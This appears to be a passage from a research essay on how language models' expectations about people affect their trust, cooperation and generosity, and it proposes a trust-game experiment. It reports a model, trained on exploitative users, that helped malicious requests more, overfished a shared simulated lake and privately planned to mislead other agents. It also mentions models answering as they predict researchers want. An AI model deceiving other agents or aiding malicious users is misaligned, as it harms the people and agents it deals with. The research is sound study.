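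The models' biases appeared mainly where money was involved. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. Jewish applicants usually got more too, by roughly $2,000 to $14,000 depending on the model, and being 60 years old raised donations by up to $1,700. The models showed little demographic bias in decisions about babysitters and trip guides. The people in the study had weaker and less consistent biases, but with only about 200 people per scenario, a moderate bias would have been hard to detect.

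A few words about a person can change what a model does with money, even when those words should be irrelevant. A sentence about the person's opinion of AI might have the same effect, and would be easy to add to the descriptions.

### Stated trust and actual choices

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' trust ratings with their bets. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. All eight gave the expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points.

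The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the real outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the more accurate one in half of the trials. The models favoured the algorithm. When the task was to predict students' performance, they placed about 70% of their bets on it.

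Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models. The next table, calculated from their regression results, shows how often a model would back the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

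The newer models mostly bet on whichever predictor had the better record. Their average ratings of experts and algorithms were close to equal, though they rated the algorithm higher more often than the expert, so the gap between ratings and bets shrank and slightly reversed. This fits the medical study by Yamin and colleagues, in which the strongest models' stated probabilities were the best guide to their decisions. But because the gap changed direction within 18 months, a fixed rule can't correct for it, and each new model would need to be tested separately.

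A model's ratings and bets can differ without being inconsistent. The models gave their ratings without seeing any track record, and someone who generally trusts cardiologists can sensibly bet against one who is wrong half the time. This doesn't justify the bets of the smaller 2024 models, which usually chose the algorithm even when the human had a far better record.

Trust between AIs shows a similar mismatch. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues tried 24 ways of making one copy of a model trust another, such as small talk or an instruction describing a long collaboration. They measured trust with a psychological questionnaire and with investment games. All nine correlations between questionnaire scores and investments were negative, although most were weak, so higher professed trust did not predict larger investments. The strongest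 correlation was −0.54, between professed faith in the partner and investments from a $1,000 budget.

In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three models which kinds of people would send more money in a trust game, then had them play it as 50 described people. The models' predictions often didn't match the choices they made in those roles. When the researchers supplied a different belief in the prompt, the match tended to get worse. An experimenter who tells a model what the public thinks therefore can't assume that the model will act on that information.

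The trust-game results of Kumar and colleagues are more relevant because they changed the expectation itself through training. In the case described in the first section, models trained on exploitative users expected about $15 back if they sent all $10 to a fair-minded AI user, much the same as those trained on helpful users, but they sent only $3.7. If returns are proportional, that would have left them with about

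10 − 3.7 + (3.7 × 1.5) ≈ $11.9,

so they gave up about $3 of expected profit. Caution could explain holding some money back, but the documents would then have changed how cautious the models were and not what they expected.

The separation between prediction and behavior is even clearer in a second model, OLMo. It predicted slightly more back from a stranger after training on exploitative users than after training on helpful ones ($13.2 against $12.6), but it sent only $1.1 instead of $3.4. It sent less without the drop in predicted returns that was supposed to explain the change.

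### Whether models see hostility in people

By default, models seem to interpret ambiguous behaviour more charitably than people do, whereas expecting hostility might lead them to read it into such behaviour. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used a story about a doctor who finds out that a colleague is billing for services he never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, four recent Claude models and Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, all attributed less self-interest and less intent to harm to him than people did.

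In a similar story about an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's written explanations mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on how the employee acted. At most 1% of Gemma's explanations did. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%, so the model could recognise malice when the story included a motive.

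Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma's ratings of people's motives were more favorable than its internal activity suggested. They trained simple statistical probes to detect each motive in that activity and compared the readings with the ratings. Both were low for malicious motives, so there was no sign that the model detected malice but left it out of its ratings. Its ratings for duty and concern for others, however, were higher than the internal readings. Whistleblowing is a flattering test because most people approve of it, and the models rated a doctor who stayed silent as less dutiful and less caring than people did.

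Training can reverse this charitable view of users. Kumar and colleagues gave their models requests with harmless, ambiguous or malicious purposes. The model trained on exploitative users attributed negative intent to 78% of the harmless requests, compared with 2% or less for the other models. It did the same for 99% of the ambiguous requests, and evidence about the particular user's past behaviour made no difference.

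Suspicion did not make that model consistently more defensive, however. On a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help), it scored 0.79 on harmless requests, a little below the original model's 0.87. On malicious requests it scored 0.27, compared with the original's 0.03. Self-protection does not easily explain why a suspicious model would give malicious users more help. Perhaps it had come to see exploitation as normal, or had picked up some traits of the users in its training documents.

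Its behaviour in a simulated fishery supports the same conclusion. Five agents shared a lake whose fish stock survived if each caught 10 tons a month. When Kumar and colleagues put one model trained on exploitative users among four ordinary ones, it caught 23 tons on average in the first month, and none of the 15 groups sustained the stock for a year. It also planned in private to mislead the others. Lying to agents that are keeping to their share is exploitation, whereas overfishing alone could be defensive if the model expected the others to overfish.

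### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment in which a model is told that its partner, or the public, likes or distrusts AI, and then measured how cooperatively it behaves. The closest is probably the work of Kumar and colleagues, whose training also changed models' answers about how people treat AI. After training on documents about exploitative users, OLMo put 99% of its probability on the statement that people treat AI assistants adversarially, whereas the original model favoured the statement that people use them fairly for their own ends. But the same documents also changed its answers about how people treat one another, so the effect of expecting hostility *to AI* remains unknown.

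Experiments suggest that a short message about a partner's identity could be enough to change a model's behaviour. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), four models played a game in which players contribute to a shared pot. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, rather than "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated.

To test this directly, researchers could first ask several models what share of American adults is more concerned than excited about AI, and record each model's error. Then, in new conversations, they would give each model a briefing containing the true figure of 52%, a false figure of 20% or 80%, or a poll on some other subject. The model would play a trust game with a randomly chosen American adult. In separate conversations, other copies with the same briefing would forecast public concern again and say how much they expected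 the partner to return. The conversations would be separate because a model that has just predicted hostility might act on that prediction merely to be consistent.

The true figure is the most informative part of the design. It would show a model that had guessed 70% that the public is friendlier than it predicted, and a model that had guessed 35% that the public is less friendly. If expectations drive behaviour, the first model should send more after reading the briefing and the second should send less. The tone of the text couldn't explain that result, because both models read the same words. Tone is a serious problem with the false figures, because a gloomy message might make a model less generous whatever the message is about.

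One way to control for tone is to vary whether the partner knows the sender is an AI, since public opinion of AI should affect the partner's behaviour only if they know. The table shows invented results, in dollars sent out of $10.

| Briefing | Partner knows the sender is an AI | Partner knows nothing about the sender |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are mainly concerned | 6.00 | 6.20 |
| 80% are mainly concerned | 4.00 | 5.60 |
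| Fall | 2.00 | 0.60 |

Here the gloomier briefing lowers transfers by $0.60 even when attitudes to AI can't matter, which leaves $1.40 that could come from what the model expects of people. The model needn't fully believe the false figures, but if they moved its forecast of public concern by 40 points, the effect would be 3.5 cents per point. A forecast that was off by 15 points, like the out-of-date one in the first section, would then change the amount sent by about 50 cents. This calculation assumes a constant effect per point, but it would at least indicate whether errors of a realistic size matter.

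Role-play needs a separate control. A model that reads that everyone hates AI might start acting like a resentful AI from a film, the kind of imitation that Tice and colleagues studied. The researchers could add a version of the trust game in which the partner can't return anything, so that the money is a gift. Fear of betrayal would give a model no reason to send less in that version. If the hostile briefing reduced gifts as much as it reduced transfers in the trust game, the model would have become less generous or changed character, and its expectation of being repaid would not explain the reduction.

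Trust games are famous, so a model may also recognise one and could then give the answer it predicts a researcher wants. Disguising the game may not prevent this. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Several models cooperate more than people in this game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither hiding the game's name nor telling a model to decide like a human reliably corrected this difference.

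A better approach is to repeat the test as ordinary work. The model could arrange a delivery for a client, with the poll result among other facts in a background file. The researchers would count how many useful details it shared with the supplier and how many unnecessary guarantees it demanded. They could also have other copies of the model rate how much each version of the task looks like a test, and check whether the effect remains in the versions that look least like one. The test should include several models from different companies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation varied widely by developer and model generation, so a result from one model would be weak evidence about the others.

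A number in a prompt may not affect a model the way an expectation learned in training does. Researchers could therefore repeat the games with copies of a model trained on matched documents, as Kumar and colleagues did in their work, where the documents differ only in whether they describe the public as liking or disliking AI.

The hypothesis also needs a direction before anyone collects data. A model that expects distrust might become guarded, or it might become more accommodating and share more to win people over. If both results counted as support, almost nothing could count against the hypothesis. It would be evidence against the claim that pessimistic expectations make models defensive if the briefings clearly changed the forecasts of public opinion but left transfers and information-sharing the same, within a margin of perhaps 10 cents in the trust game. The claim would also fail if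 transfers fell just as much when the partner didn't know the sender was an AI, or if the true figure moved the overly pessimistic and overly optimistic models in the same direction. If the forecasts of public concern changed but the expected repayment did not, the likeliest explanation would be that models reasonably don't assume that someone who worries about AI will cheat an AI.
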